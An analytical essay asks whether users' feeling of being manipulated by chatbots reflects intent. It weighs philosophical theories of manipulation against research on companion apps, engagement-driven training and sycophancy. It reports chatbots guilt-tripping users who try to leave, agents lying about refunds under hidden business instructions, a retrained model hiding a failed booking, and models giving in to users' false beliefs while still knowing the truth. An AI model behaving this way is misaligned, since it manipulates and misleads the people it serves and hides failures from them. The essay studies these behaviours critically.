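# Does a user's sense of being manipulated by a chatbot track any intent in the system?

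## What it means to feel manipulated by a chatbot, and who could have meant it

Most current chatbots, the computer programs that converse in ordinary language, run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to continue a piece of writing. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT and "companion" apps that offer friendship or romance. Users sometimes complain that a chatbot manipulated them by flattering them, making them feel guilty, or steering them toward something they had not meant to do. The same complaint about a person usually includes an accusation about motive, but with a chatbot any motive is uncertain. The feeling might reflect a plan in the model, an instruction from the company that runs it, a tendency learned in training, or nothing in the system at all.

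Suppose a user tells a companion chatbot that they are going to cancel their paid subscription. The chatbot replies, "Are you sure? You told me these talks were the only thing helping you sleep." The user feels guilty and hesitates, then suspects that the chatbot has manipulated them.

Replies of this kind are common. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. At five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used guilt, pleading or similar pressure, ranging from 13.5% at Chai to 59% at PolyBuzz. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced none. De Freitas and his co-authors take this contrast as support for the idea that design intent shapes what an app does. That may be right, but one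 app is weak evidence. The audit recorded only what the apps wrote, not why, and Flourish could differ from the other five in its underlying model or training as easily as in its makers' intentions.

### How a chatbot comes to write a sentence

Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short explainer from the company that makes the Claude chatbots, describes AI assistants as "grown" through training, unlike ordinary programmed software. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the longer account. Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in each of a vast collection of documents. So much of this text is about people that predicting it well requires some grasp of how they behave. In one of the paper's examples, a model at this early stage completes a story in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself.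 To make a chatbot from such a model, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and have the model write the assistant's lines.

Next, in feedback training, developers adjust the model to produce more of the outputs that people, or models of people, rate highly. Marks et al. describe the aim as helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies, but the method works with any rating, including one based on how long users stay.

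Finally, a company that offers the chatbot to the public usually writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally never sees. The system prompt changes only the text that the model continues, not the model itself, but this can be enough to change what the chatbot tells users. In one test in *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), the most effective rewrite of the system prompt cut the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended a sponsored option from 45% to 26%.

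### Four histories of one sentence

Each of these stages could have produced the line about sleep. Suppose first that the company used the system prompt to tell the model to retain subscribers who want to leave, and the model complied with whatever material the conversation offered. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) gives an idea of how readily models do this. It tested 18 models as customer-service agents with simulated customers in eight settings, including subscription cancellation. It scored only cases in which the customer was owed something and the model had already shown, in answer to a neutral question, that it knew this. When hidden instructions told the agent to deny the entitlement and make up a reason, the models made false claims in about 69% of cases. When the instructions mentioned only a business interest in the denial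 and never asked for a lie, they still did so in about 24 to 25% of cases.

The models varied widely around these averages. GPT-5.5 made no false claims in either condition, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro made them in more than half of the cases when told only of the business interest. A false claim about a refund is cruder than a guilt appeal, but the same point applies to both. A company can get a chatbot to pressure a customer by ordering it to or merely by mentioning what the company would like to happen, and a customer who reads one such reply has no good way to tell which the company did.

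In the second history, nobody asked the chatbot to manipulate users, but feedback training rewarded replies that kept people talking. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system at Chai Research, whose app is one of the six in the audit. The researchers trained a second model to score possible replies for engagement. Under one of their labelling rules, a past reply counted as engaging if the user answered it at all. The app then generated several candidate replies and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised retention by more than 30%. Under that labelling rule, a gracious farewell scores zero because the user leaves, while "Are you sure?" invites an answer, so the training could favour replies that make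 users feel guilty about leaving even if nobody at the company had thought about guilt.

Irvine and colleagues used the scores only to choose among replies and did not retrain the chatbot on them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did retrain a model, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the simulated users tended to give bad ratings when they heard about the error. The model learned to hide the failure, sometimes by talking the user out of the trip: "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Nobody instructed the model to do this, and its reply closely resembles the subscription reply.

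The third history is the one that "manipulation" most naturally brings to mind. The model has the user's remark about sleep in its context, works out that a reminder will cause guilt and that guilt will keep the user subscribed, and writes the sentence for that reason. Many models now write out their reasoning before they reply, and that text might show such a process. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) prints a trace from a model that is assessing whether to discontinue a research programme. The model calculates that the cut would save $75,000 and lift projected operating income from $9.77 million past the $9.8 million target on which the chief executive's bonus depends. The same trace includes a line about the need for an objective assessment. The paper sensibly presents its excerpts as illustrations, "not tests of intent". Williams and colleagues gave their retrained models a hidden scratchpad and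 found some text that read like strategy, but more that rationalised whatever training had rewarded. A written thought such as "guilt will keep them here" could therefore belong to the second history as well as the third.

The remaining explanation is imitation. Novels, film scripts and forum posts are full of people asking others not to leave, and a model that has learned from such text may produce the next line of the scene with no reward or goal behind it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call this the simplest way for manipulation to arise in a language model, and note that developers would struggle to filter manipulation out of the training text because it can be so subtle. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a fragment about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued by giving the goal as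 making paperclips, a standard example in writing about runaway AI. They find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training would have encouraged that goal, and conclude that the model probably took it from those stories.

The four histories can also combine. For example, a retention instruction may prompt a phrase that the model learned from novels and that feedback training then made more likely. Such combinations probably occur in commercial apps at least sometimes.

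### Five claims inside one complaint

"It manipulated me" packs together at least five claims, and each can be true while others are false:

1. The chatbot pushed me.
2. I could not see the push.
3. It went against my interests.
4. It was on purpose.
5. The purpose belonged to the model, to the company, or to nobody.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar separation, sorting notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. In their usage, a system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour would earn it more reward in training. An incentive can exist without the system acting on it or anyone having planned it.

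From here on, a "push" means any systematic influence of a chatbot's output on a user's beliefs, feelings or choices, whatever its cause. The influence has to be systematic because one user's hesitation on one evening could have had many causes. De Freitas and colleagues made a comparison that a single user cannot. In one of their experiments, 1,161 adults chatted with a chatbot for fifteen minutes, said goodbye, and received one of six fixed replies. Those who got a neutral farewell stayed for 16 seconds on average. Those who got "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" stayed for 42 seconds, and those who got a hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say stayed for 98. This suggests that replies like the one about sleep do push people, at least for a minute or so.

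It can be hard to say whether the user could see the influence, because only part of it may be visible. The user can quote the appeal to guilt word for word, but can't see a retention instruction or a reward for long conversations. Carroll and colleagues find no general answer to which kind of ignorance makes influence covert. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between a user's noticing a cue and interpreting it. A person can miss the guilt appeal, notice it and take it for concern, or notice it and resist.

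The third claim may be false in the example. If the talks do help the user sleep, a moment's hesitation could spare them a bad decision. They might still have a separate grievance, that someone with a stake in their staying controlled the chatbot. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that a developer has a conflict of interest when it profits from engagement and also controls the features that shape how the chatbot responds, such as training, persona and memory. On this account, the conflict is a breach of loyalty to the user whether or not it does any harm. The reminder about sleep could depend on one of these features, since an app without memory of earlier chats might have nothing to remind the user of.

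The user reads the same words in all four histories, so the first three claims are about equally true in each. The histories differ on the last two claims. Intent here means producing an output in order to have an effect, so that the effect explains why the output appeared.

| History | What explains the sentence | Whose purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Retention instruction | The company wanted subscribers to stay and wrote that into the system prompt | The company's |
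| Feedback training | Similar replies kept earlier users talking, and training favoured them | The company's if it chose the reward to get such replies; otherwise nobody's |
| Reasoning about guilt | The model expected guilt to keep this user | The model's, perhaps in service of the company's |
| Imitation | People in the training text talk this way | Nobody's |

In the awkward case of feedback training, a sentence's effect on users helps explain why the chatbot produced it, but through what happened during training, with no plan at the moment of speaking. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) discusses a parallel case. An engineer builds a recommendation algorithm to show people videos that interest them, and it ends up serving extremist propaganda and gun advertisements because viewers cannot look away. The engineer never intended this. The essay contrasts the algorithm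 with a stranger in a restaurant who looks like the ex-partner Daniel used to drink with. Daniel, three months sober, sees the stranger and suddenly wants to get drunk. The stranger has influenced Daniel and bypassed his judgement, but the stranger's looks have nothing to do with their effect on him. The essay counts the algorithm as a manipulator but not the stranger, since only the algorithm's behaviour exists partly because of what it does to people. Philosophers disagree about whether manipulation requires intention. By the essay's test, a reply that came from feedback training would resemble the algorithm, and one that came from pure imitation would be closer to the stranger.

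"Nobody's" in the last row needs a qualification. Marks and colleagues distinguish the language model from the assistant character it writes for, and they think it reasonable to speak of the character's goals even where it is doubtful to speak of the model's. The model may be imitating a character who wants the user to stay. They leave open whether the model has any agency of its own outside the character.

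A user's complaint of manipulation does not establish who, if anyone, intended it. When Shi and colleagues showed 34 people manipulative chatbot replies beside neutral ones, participants differed on whether companies and developers, the model, or users themselves were responsible, and often described the responsibility as shared or unclear.

### When a feeling tracks intent

A feeling of being manipulated tracks intent if it is more common when intent is present than when it is absent, other things being equal. Those other things include the user, the setting, and the strength and kind of push. They cannot include every word of the conversation, because the user has only the conversation to go on, and two identical transcripts will give the same person the same feeling whatever produced them. The feeling can therefore track intent only if intent changes the conversation in a way that a push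 without intent would not. For instance, the chatbot might switch from appealing to guilt to offering a discount as soon as guilt fails.

An example with invented numbers shows why the push must be held fixed. Suppose 60% of users who meet a push feel manipulated, and 10% of those who don't, regardless of anyone's intent. Suppose also that chatbots with a retention plan behind them push half of their users, and chatbots without one push a tenth. Then 35% of users in the first group will feel manipulated, and 15% in the second. The feeling is more than twice as common where there is a plan, but only because those chatbots push more users. Among users who met a push, the rate is 60% in both groups.

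De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 American adults a goodbye to a fictional companion app, followed by either a neutral reply or one of the five pressuring replies that had lengthened conversations in the earlier experiment. Participants rated all five as more manipulative than the neutral reply. No model was composing the replies, so the system had no intent in any condition, and the difference in ratings came from the wording alone. The comparison was an extra check that the researchers had not preregistered, and participants only imagined using the app. The study also leaves open whether real intent would have raised the ratings further. Testing that would require keeping the pressure constant while varying the intent behind it.

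## Whether manipulation requires an intention

The people in that last experiment rated fixed sentences as manipulative even though no model had composed them. Whether such a rating can be correct depends on whether manipulation requires someone who intends to have an effect. If it does, a user who says "it manipulated me" is also making a claim about a mind. Otherwise, the complaint may be only about the words and how they came to be there.

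Philosophers have mostly argued about this with examples of people influencing people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing while she plans to do another, and who has failed to change her mind by giving her reasons. The entry lists ten tactics he might try next, including charm, exaggeration, nagging, sulking and making her feel guilty about her preference. The chatbot's reply about sleep would fit on that list. But Irving wants something from Tonya, so a theory built on cases like his may include an intention from the start.

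### Theories built on people

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting them. A persuader, by contrast, openly offers reasons, and a coercer openly removes every reasonable option except the one they want chosen. On this account, people who find out they were manipulated feel "played" because they realise they had misunderstood their own motives.

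This describes the retention instruction well. The company meant to influence the user, the system prompt hid that aim, and the remark about sleep revealed a weak point. It does not describe imitation, where nobody intended to influence the user. It may or may not describe feedback training, depending on whether the company chose its reward to get such replies.

Robert Noggle, in a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that goes beyond planting false beliefs. In his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of such standards, as Iago does when he stokes Othello's jealousy.

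Guilt about cancelling an app seems clearly misplaced, since nobody is obliged to remain a customer. But Noggle's definition depends on what the manipulator attempts to do. A company that told its model only to keep subscribers, and never thought about guilt, did not attempt to cause misplaced guilt. The model may have done so, but only if it can attempt such a thing. Other philosophers look at whether the resulting state of mind is faulty. Anne Barnhill's definition, for example, requires the influence to make someone fall short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that typically, or in the present context probably, go against their self-interest. It does not require the manipulator to have any particular state of mind, so the reply about sleep could qualify in all four histories.

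Nagging and sulking can work on a person who has no false beliefs or misplaced emotions, so trickery does not explain them. Philosophers describe these cases as pressure, meaning that the manipulator makes the consequences of refusing worse without making refusal impossible. In Faden, Beauchamp and King's example, a doctor lets a patient know that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient is unconvinced but takes the drug to stay on good terms. A companion app whose character acts hurt whenever the user says goodbye applies similar pressure.

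Few of these philosophers claim that all manipulation is pressure, so the word covers two rather different things, trickery and pressure. In his later theory, from 2025, Noggle tries to unite them by treating all manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. With trickery the mistake is a faulty belief or feeling, and with pressure it is acting against one's own better judgement. A subscriber who still thinks it best to cancel, but stays only to stop feeling guilty, would have made the second kind of mistake.

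Michael Klenk's theory makes it easier to count machines as manipulators. His *(Online) Manipulation* calls manipulation careless influence, and his chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022) explains that the manipulator chooses a means of influence because it works on the target, whether or not it shows the target any reasons. Klenk compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, talk by someone who does not care whether it is true. He has since replaced "carelessness" with "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because the old word suggested laziness, though many manipulators plan with great care.

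Klenk's theory helps explain how the reminder in the subscription example could be manipulative even though it may be true and relevant. A friend could say the same thing so that the user would consider their sleep. For Klenk, the difference lies in why the speaker chose to say it. A system that scores replies by whether users answer, as Chai's did, would rank an empty or misleading remark above the reminder if it drew more answers. So on this theory, feedback training can produce manipulation even when the resulting sentence happens to contain a good reason.

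It is harder to say whether imitation counts as manipulation. A model that writes the next line of a familiar scene has no regard for the user's reasons, but that can't be enough to make it manipulative, since a rock has no regard for them either. In "Manipulative Machines", another chapter of the same book, Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and Michaelson point out that a lack of concern is "insufficient" only where some norm demands more. It seems more natural to demand concern of the company than of the model, since the company can check what its chatbot tells people who are leaving.

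Marcia Baron and Kate Manne still require an intention, but a much weaker one. Baron requires only that the manipulator aims to get the other person to do something and is reckless about how. The manipulator need not think of this as manipulation, or even be aware of the aim. Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. Joan has no conscious wish for that, but Manne still thinks she is manipulative. Small children can also seem manipulative, though they could hardly form the elaborate plans that some theories require.

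On Baron's version, the company that told its model to keep subscribers manipulated the user even if no one there thought of using guilt, because it had an aim and did not care how the model achieved it. Much the same is true of a company that trains a chatbot for engagement and selects replies by their scores. Both companies could argue under Noggle's 1996 definition that they never tried to cause misplaced feelings, but under Baron's that defense comes close to admitting recklessness.

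### Definitions written for machines

AI researchers have a practical reason to leave intent out of a definition of manipulation, since they don't know how to find it in a system. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) defines manipulation for systems that act only by producing text. A system's communication is manipulative if a person responds in a way that benefits the system because the message bypassed their deliberation, left them with a faulty mental state, or pressured them by attaching a penalty to refusal. The paper states explicitly that the system need not intend to manipulate anyone.

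"Benefits" here refers to the objective for which developers trained the system, so a response benefits a chatbot if it brings a higher reward. The condition separates manipulation that the objective encourages from mere error. If developers trained the chatbot for engagement, the objective rewards a reply that makes a user feel guilty and stay. A chatbot trained only to imitate text gets no higher reward when the user hesitates, so its reply would be an error, however much it resembled a guilt trip. The condition fits the retention instruction poorly, because a system prompt doesn't change the training objective and the party that benefits is the company. Kenton and colleagues were concerned with harms that designers cause by accident, which probably explains the poor fit.

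They concede that the definition is broad enough to include jokes that set up a false belief for the punchline, stories with plot twists, and graphic warnings about smoking. They want to know about all such behaviour, which is reasonable for a laboratory, but a definition this broad is a poor guide to whether a user has a grievance.

Carroll and colleagues sort notions of manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, but do not settle on one definition. They say that a system intends a behaviour if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, and they stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status. A definition that includes intent needs a way to measure it, and researchers have not agreed on one. Leaving intent out can mean counting accidents as manipulation, such as when a system trying actions at random during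 training happens on one that is covert, harmful and well rewarded. Carroll and colleagues think it too lax to call that manipulation if the system does not keep doing it. They also think the training objective is too narrow a guide to a system's incentives, because it would not reveal habits learned from the training text.

### Road signs, mud and recommendation algorithms

Any theory of manipulation that does not require intent risks counting accidents as manipulation. If the wind turns a road sign and a driver ends up at the wrong café, the sign has given the driver a false belief, but it would be odd to say that it manipulated anyone. Pepp and colleagues use the case of Jane, who has avoided cracks in the pavement since learning a childhood rhyme about them. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack. The mud gives her a false belief, an unhelpful desire and needless anxiety, so it meets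 every condition in Barnhill's definition, but it has not manipulated her.

They reply that a feature or behaviour manipulates people only if its tendency to influence them in that way helps explain why it is there. This is the condition that separated the video algorithm from Daniel's stranger in the restaurant. The mud fails it, because the fact that cracks frighten Jane does not explain why the mud looks like one. Joan's presents meet it, since their power to make relatives feel guilty helps explain why she sends them, whatever she tells herself. An advertising jingle may meet it too, if advertisers keep repeating it because it gets people to buy on impulse.

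The road sign shows how this condition differs from intent. If the café's owner turned the sign, the owner's plan explains its position. But a chain of cafés might move its signs at random every month and keep whichever positions bring in the most customers, without anybody checking where the signs point. Some of those positions will mislead drivers and will have been kept because they do, although nobody planned it. Feedback training resembles the chain of cafés, so under this condition it can produce manipulation, while the wind still cannot.

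The condition also handles the case of random action that troubles Carroll and colleagues. When a system first tries a guilt appeal by chance, the appeal's effect on people does not explain why the system made it. The effect does explain the system's use of the appeal once training has rewarded it and made it common.

However, imitation shows that this condition is too loose. People in novels beg each other to stay partly because begging tends to work, and a model that learned from novels writes such lines because those people said them. The power of the words to sway people therefore indirectly helps explain the chatbot's reply too. The condition needs a limit on how far back the explanation can go. It seems more sensible to count only this model's own training rewards and instructions, in which case pure imitation would not meet the condition.

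The best argument against requiring intent comes from systems whose makers did not foresee the effects, such as the video algorithm in Cardiff University's essay. If manipulation requires intent, and neither the engineer nor the algorithm had any, then nothing manipulated the viewers, however well the algorithm exploited them.

A defender of intent can accept that result and consistently say that the algorithm manipulates only in a loose sense, as a thermometer "tells" people the temperature. Pepp and colleagues doubt that this gives people the concept they need. They argue that one legitimate use of the word "manipulation" is to pick out things that keep producing this sort of influence, so that somebody can stop them. A recommender whose features persist because they exploit people is worth policing, whereas chance cases like the mud are too many and too varied. A regulator could examine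 what keeps the recommender's features in place without guessing at anyone's mental states. Pepp and her co-authors rely more on this argument than on any claim about what people already mean by "manipulation", since they doubt that people share a single concept.

Their argument is persuasive for its stated purpose. It is less persuasive for deciding how much to blame a company, because blame depends heavily on whether the company planned to exploit people or merely failed to check.

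### Open guilt trips

Whether manipulation must be covert is also in dispute. Susser and colleagues say it must be, and Carroll and colleagues think covertness is likely a prerequisite. They reason that influence a person knows about is persuasion if the person agrees to it and coercion if not, so influence can be manipulation only if the person does not know about it.

A guilt trip fits neither description. Klenk borrows an example from Barnhill in which Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels very guilty and cancels. Mike hides nothing, and Janice cancels out of guilt, not because of new evidence about New York. He also doesn't coerce her, at least in the sense that Carroll and colleagues adopt, of leaving someone only one acceptable choice, because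 she could still go. Klenk adds a harsher case from Moti Gorin, in which Adams drinks in front of a recovering alcoholic, offers her alcohol and praises drunkenness, openly hoping to ruin her chance of a promotion.

Susser and colleagues suspect that people who guilt others openly tried to hide the strategy and failed, which makes these cases attempted manipulation. Once a person knows that somebody is trying to influence them, they can take that into account as they would any other influence. This is hard to accept in Janice's case, because Mike got what he wanted. Open pleading also kept users talking longer in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues.

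Manipulation does not always have a hidden purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teenager who nags for a new phone and makes no secret of wanting one. Requiring a hidden purpose is still more promising than requiring hidden pressure, and it fits the subscription reply, which expresses concern for the user's sleep and leaves out the monthly fee.

Klenk admits that if manipulation need not be covert, we lose a simple way to distinguish it from coercion. If an influence is open, the target seems either to go along willingly, in which case it is unclear what was wrong with the influence, or to have no real choice. He distinguishes manipulation from coercion by the influencer's carelessness instead.

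Whether manipulation must be hidden affects what a user's feeling of being manipulated can show. If it must be hidden, a user who recognises a guilt appeal as it arrives has caught an attempt, and the accurate feeling is a sign that the attempt failed. Only a later feeling, such as suspicion after the user has already hesitated, could be a sign that the manipulation succeeded. If manipulation can be open, a user may recognise the appeal, give in to it anyway, and correctly call it manipulation while it is happening.

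### Right about the manipulation, wrong about the motive

The table applies the main theories to the four histories of the reply about sleep. It assumes that the user's guilt was misplaced and kept them subscribed, and that they did not see through the reply at the time.

| Theory | Retention instruction | Feedback training | Reasoning about guilt | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Yes, by the company | Only if the company chose the reward to get such replies | Yes, if a model can intend | No |
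| Noggle (1996): attempted trickery | Only if the company or the model meant to cause misplaced guilt | Only if the company meant to cause misplaced guilt | Yes, if a model can attempt this | No |
| Baron: an aim plus recklessness | Yes, by the company | Yes, if the company aimed to keep users talking | Yes, if a model can intend | No |
| Klenk: indifference to reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
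| Kenton and colleagues: benefit to the system | Unclear | Yes | Yes, if the user's staying serves the system's objective | No |
| Pepp and colleagues: present because of its effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably not |

The feedback training column matters most for the user's complaint. Under the last three theories, a user can be right that the chatbot manipulated them but wrong that anybody meant it to. Williams and colleagues came close to producing a laboratory example of this when they retrained a booking chatbot and it talked simulated users out of their trips. In his chapter in Jongepier and Klenk, Klenk goes further and argues that a person can be manipulated without a manipulator. On his account, a person's behaviour counts as manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and technology can bring about injustice without having any agency.

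Manne takes the opposite view of influence with no motive behind it. In a footnote that Pepp and colleagues quote, she says that if Joan had no manipulative end, even an unconscious one, her presents would probably not be manipulative, though her relatives might still end up "feeling as if they had been treated manipulatively". If Manne is right, and the company had no such end either, the user who feels manipulated by the feedback-trained chatbot probably was not. Klenk and Manne could agree on every fact about the chatbot, its training and the user's feeling, and still disagree about whether the user was manipulated.

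According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill advises worrying less about the definition and asking which feature of an influence prompted the charge of manipulation and whether that feature is objectionable. In that spirit, "manipulation" from here on means influence that works by hiding itself, misleading, pressuring or exploiting a weakness instead of giving reasons, and intent is a separate question.

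## How training makes a chatbot push users without a plan

A chatbot trained on feedback can manipulate a user even though nobody meant it to. In each round of training, developers score the model's responses and adjust the model toward the ones that score well. According to OpenAI's post-mortem *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the scores combine several reward signals, which may measure whether a response is correct, safe or helpful and whether users like it.

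After many rounds of training, the developers release the model. It gets no reward while it talks to a user, but it still writes in the ways that had scored well.

### The arithmetic of a small preference

Developers don't let the scores reshape a model without limit, because the scores are only a rough guide to what they want. The standard method looks for the model with the highest average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The penalty is a number β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The best model under this rule has a known form:

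π\*(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

Here x is the model's whole input, including the system prompt and the conversation so far, and y is one possible reply. π0(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives that reply, and π\*(y|x) is the probability after training. r(x,y) is the reward for the reply in that context. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from its starting probabilities. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so each reply's new probability is its old probability times its exponential term, rescaled so that the probabilities of all replies add up to one.

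Suppose a user shows a chatbot a mediocre poem, and the chatbot has two possible replies, one flattering and one frank, each with a 50% probability. The flattering reply earns 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The rescaling affects both replies equally, so the odds of flattery rise by a factor of exp(0.2/0.1) = e², to about 7.4 to 1. That is a probability of about 88%. If the developers halve β, the probability rises to 98%.

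A reward gap of 0.2 can come from a very mild preference. Developers often derive rewards from raters' choices between pairs of replies, using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the reward gap is the log-odds that a rater picks one reply over the other. In this model, a gap of 0.2 means raters chose the flattering reply about 55% of the time. Training on the choices of nearly indifferent raters can therefore produce a chatbot that flatters in almost nine cases out of ten.

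The effect also depends on how likely the reply was before training. With the same reward gap, a reply that starts at a probability of 1% rises only to about 7%, and one that the starting model would never write stays at zero.

The formula describes how often a trained model gives each reply, not how it arrives at the reply. A model could praise poems 88% of the time through a fixed habit, or by working out each time what would please the poet. That rate is therefore compatible with a plan but doesn't require one.

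Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this formula (their β is the inverse of the one here) to work out when training makes a model agree more with users' mistakes. This happens when the exponential term is higher on average for replies that agree with the mistake than for replies that correct it. Because of the exponential, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. The shift is greatest when the starting model is about equally likely to agree or correct, and almost vanishes when it already gives one kind of reply nearly every time.

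They then measured how often real reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters, score agreement higher than accuracy. For each factual question in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one, they had a language model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. They also generated several replies and kept the best-scoring one, as Chai's app did. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies scored higher and reduced it on the others. Feedback training therefore makes a model more sycophantic only where the ratings favour agreement, and on most of these questions they favoured the factual replies.

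Raters may prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. The second reason should matter more when the same person writes the prompt and rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that having one person do both produces more sycophantic models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

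This can happen because r in the formula is the sum of several signals. With invented numbers, if the main signal lowers the reward for flattery by 0.1 and the thumbs ratings raise it by 0.3, the net effect is an increase of 0.2, as in the poem example.

Users complained that the new model was too fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage and began to restore the earlier version the next day.

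OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of the evaluations the company used to approve releases tracked sycophancy, which its published guidelines for its models discourage. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model that has learned to earn thumbs-up will tend to score well on them. The testers' unease was better evidence because it did not come from those ratings. The testers were right about the behaviour, but OpenAI could not tell from their unease whether the model had a plan.

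This is a company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check how much weight it gave each signal. The quick withdrawal fits an accident better than a scheme to flatter people. But OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a post from a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and that was a choice. On Baron's theory, an aim plus recklessness is enough for manipulation, so whether this case qualifies depends on whether it was reckless to overrule the testers.

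### How far the models of 2026 give way

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by disagreeing with a model and counting how often it changes its answer. But models also change their answers when someone simply asks again. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, corrected for this by replaying each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once without it. They tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, on 240 short moral cases.

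When the user stated the opposite verdict fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than in a replay without that statement. The difference was 25.5 points for Claude Sonnet 5, and there was none for Claude Opus 5. When the user mildly disputed the answer without offering another, the difference was less than 5 points for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest, at 21.7 points. Across ten of the models, how much a model changed its answers under stated opinions ranked it almost independently of how much it did so under bare challenges. A single sycophancy score is therefore close to meaningless unless it is reported with the kind of pushback used.

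Models give in more often when arguments go on longer. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn, mistaken user for up to 25 turns. In one set of 100 conversations, the user held a false factual belief, such as that stoplights detect cars by weight. In another set, the user took a stereotype for granted. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the chatbot came to assert the user's view as its own.

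| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | False belief, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 65 | 0 | 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 74 | 9 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 92 | 30 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 97 | 41 | 62 |

The figures for false beliefs are slightly too high because they include the 2 to 8% of conversations in which the model never gave the correct answer. Few real users will argue about stoplights for 25 turns. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, including its own.

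Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in to the user and its written reasoning could be read. In 50 to 89% of those turns, the reasoning still contained the correct position. They suggest that the model chooses to please the user. The finding is evidence against the explanation that the model didn't know the correct position, but a strong habit of agreeing could produce the same result.

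Sycophancy shows little sign of fading. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model it tested gave users more considerations for their view than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared three generations of Google's Gemini models and found mean sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48, so the newest scored about the same as the oldest.

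In both tests of pushback, the model yields to the user. This can in turn influence the user, who may become more confident in a mistake when a knowledgeable-sounding system agrees with them. In moral cases, it is harder to say the model has done anything wrong, because a changed verdict may be a reasonable second thought.

### Sycophancy before the ratings

Much of the writing on sycophancy attributes it to human ratings, and there is direct evidence for this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, by Sharma and colleagues, examined a set of human preference data from Anthropic and found that a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred, as reported in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

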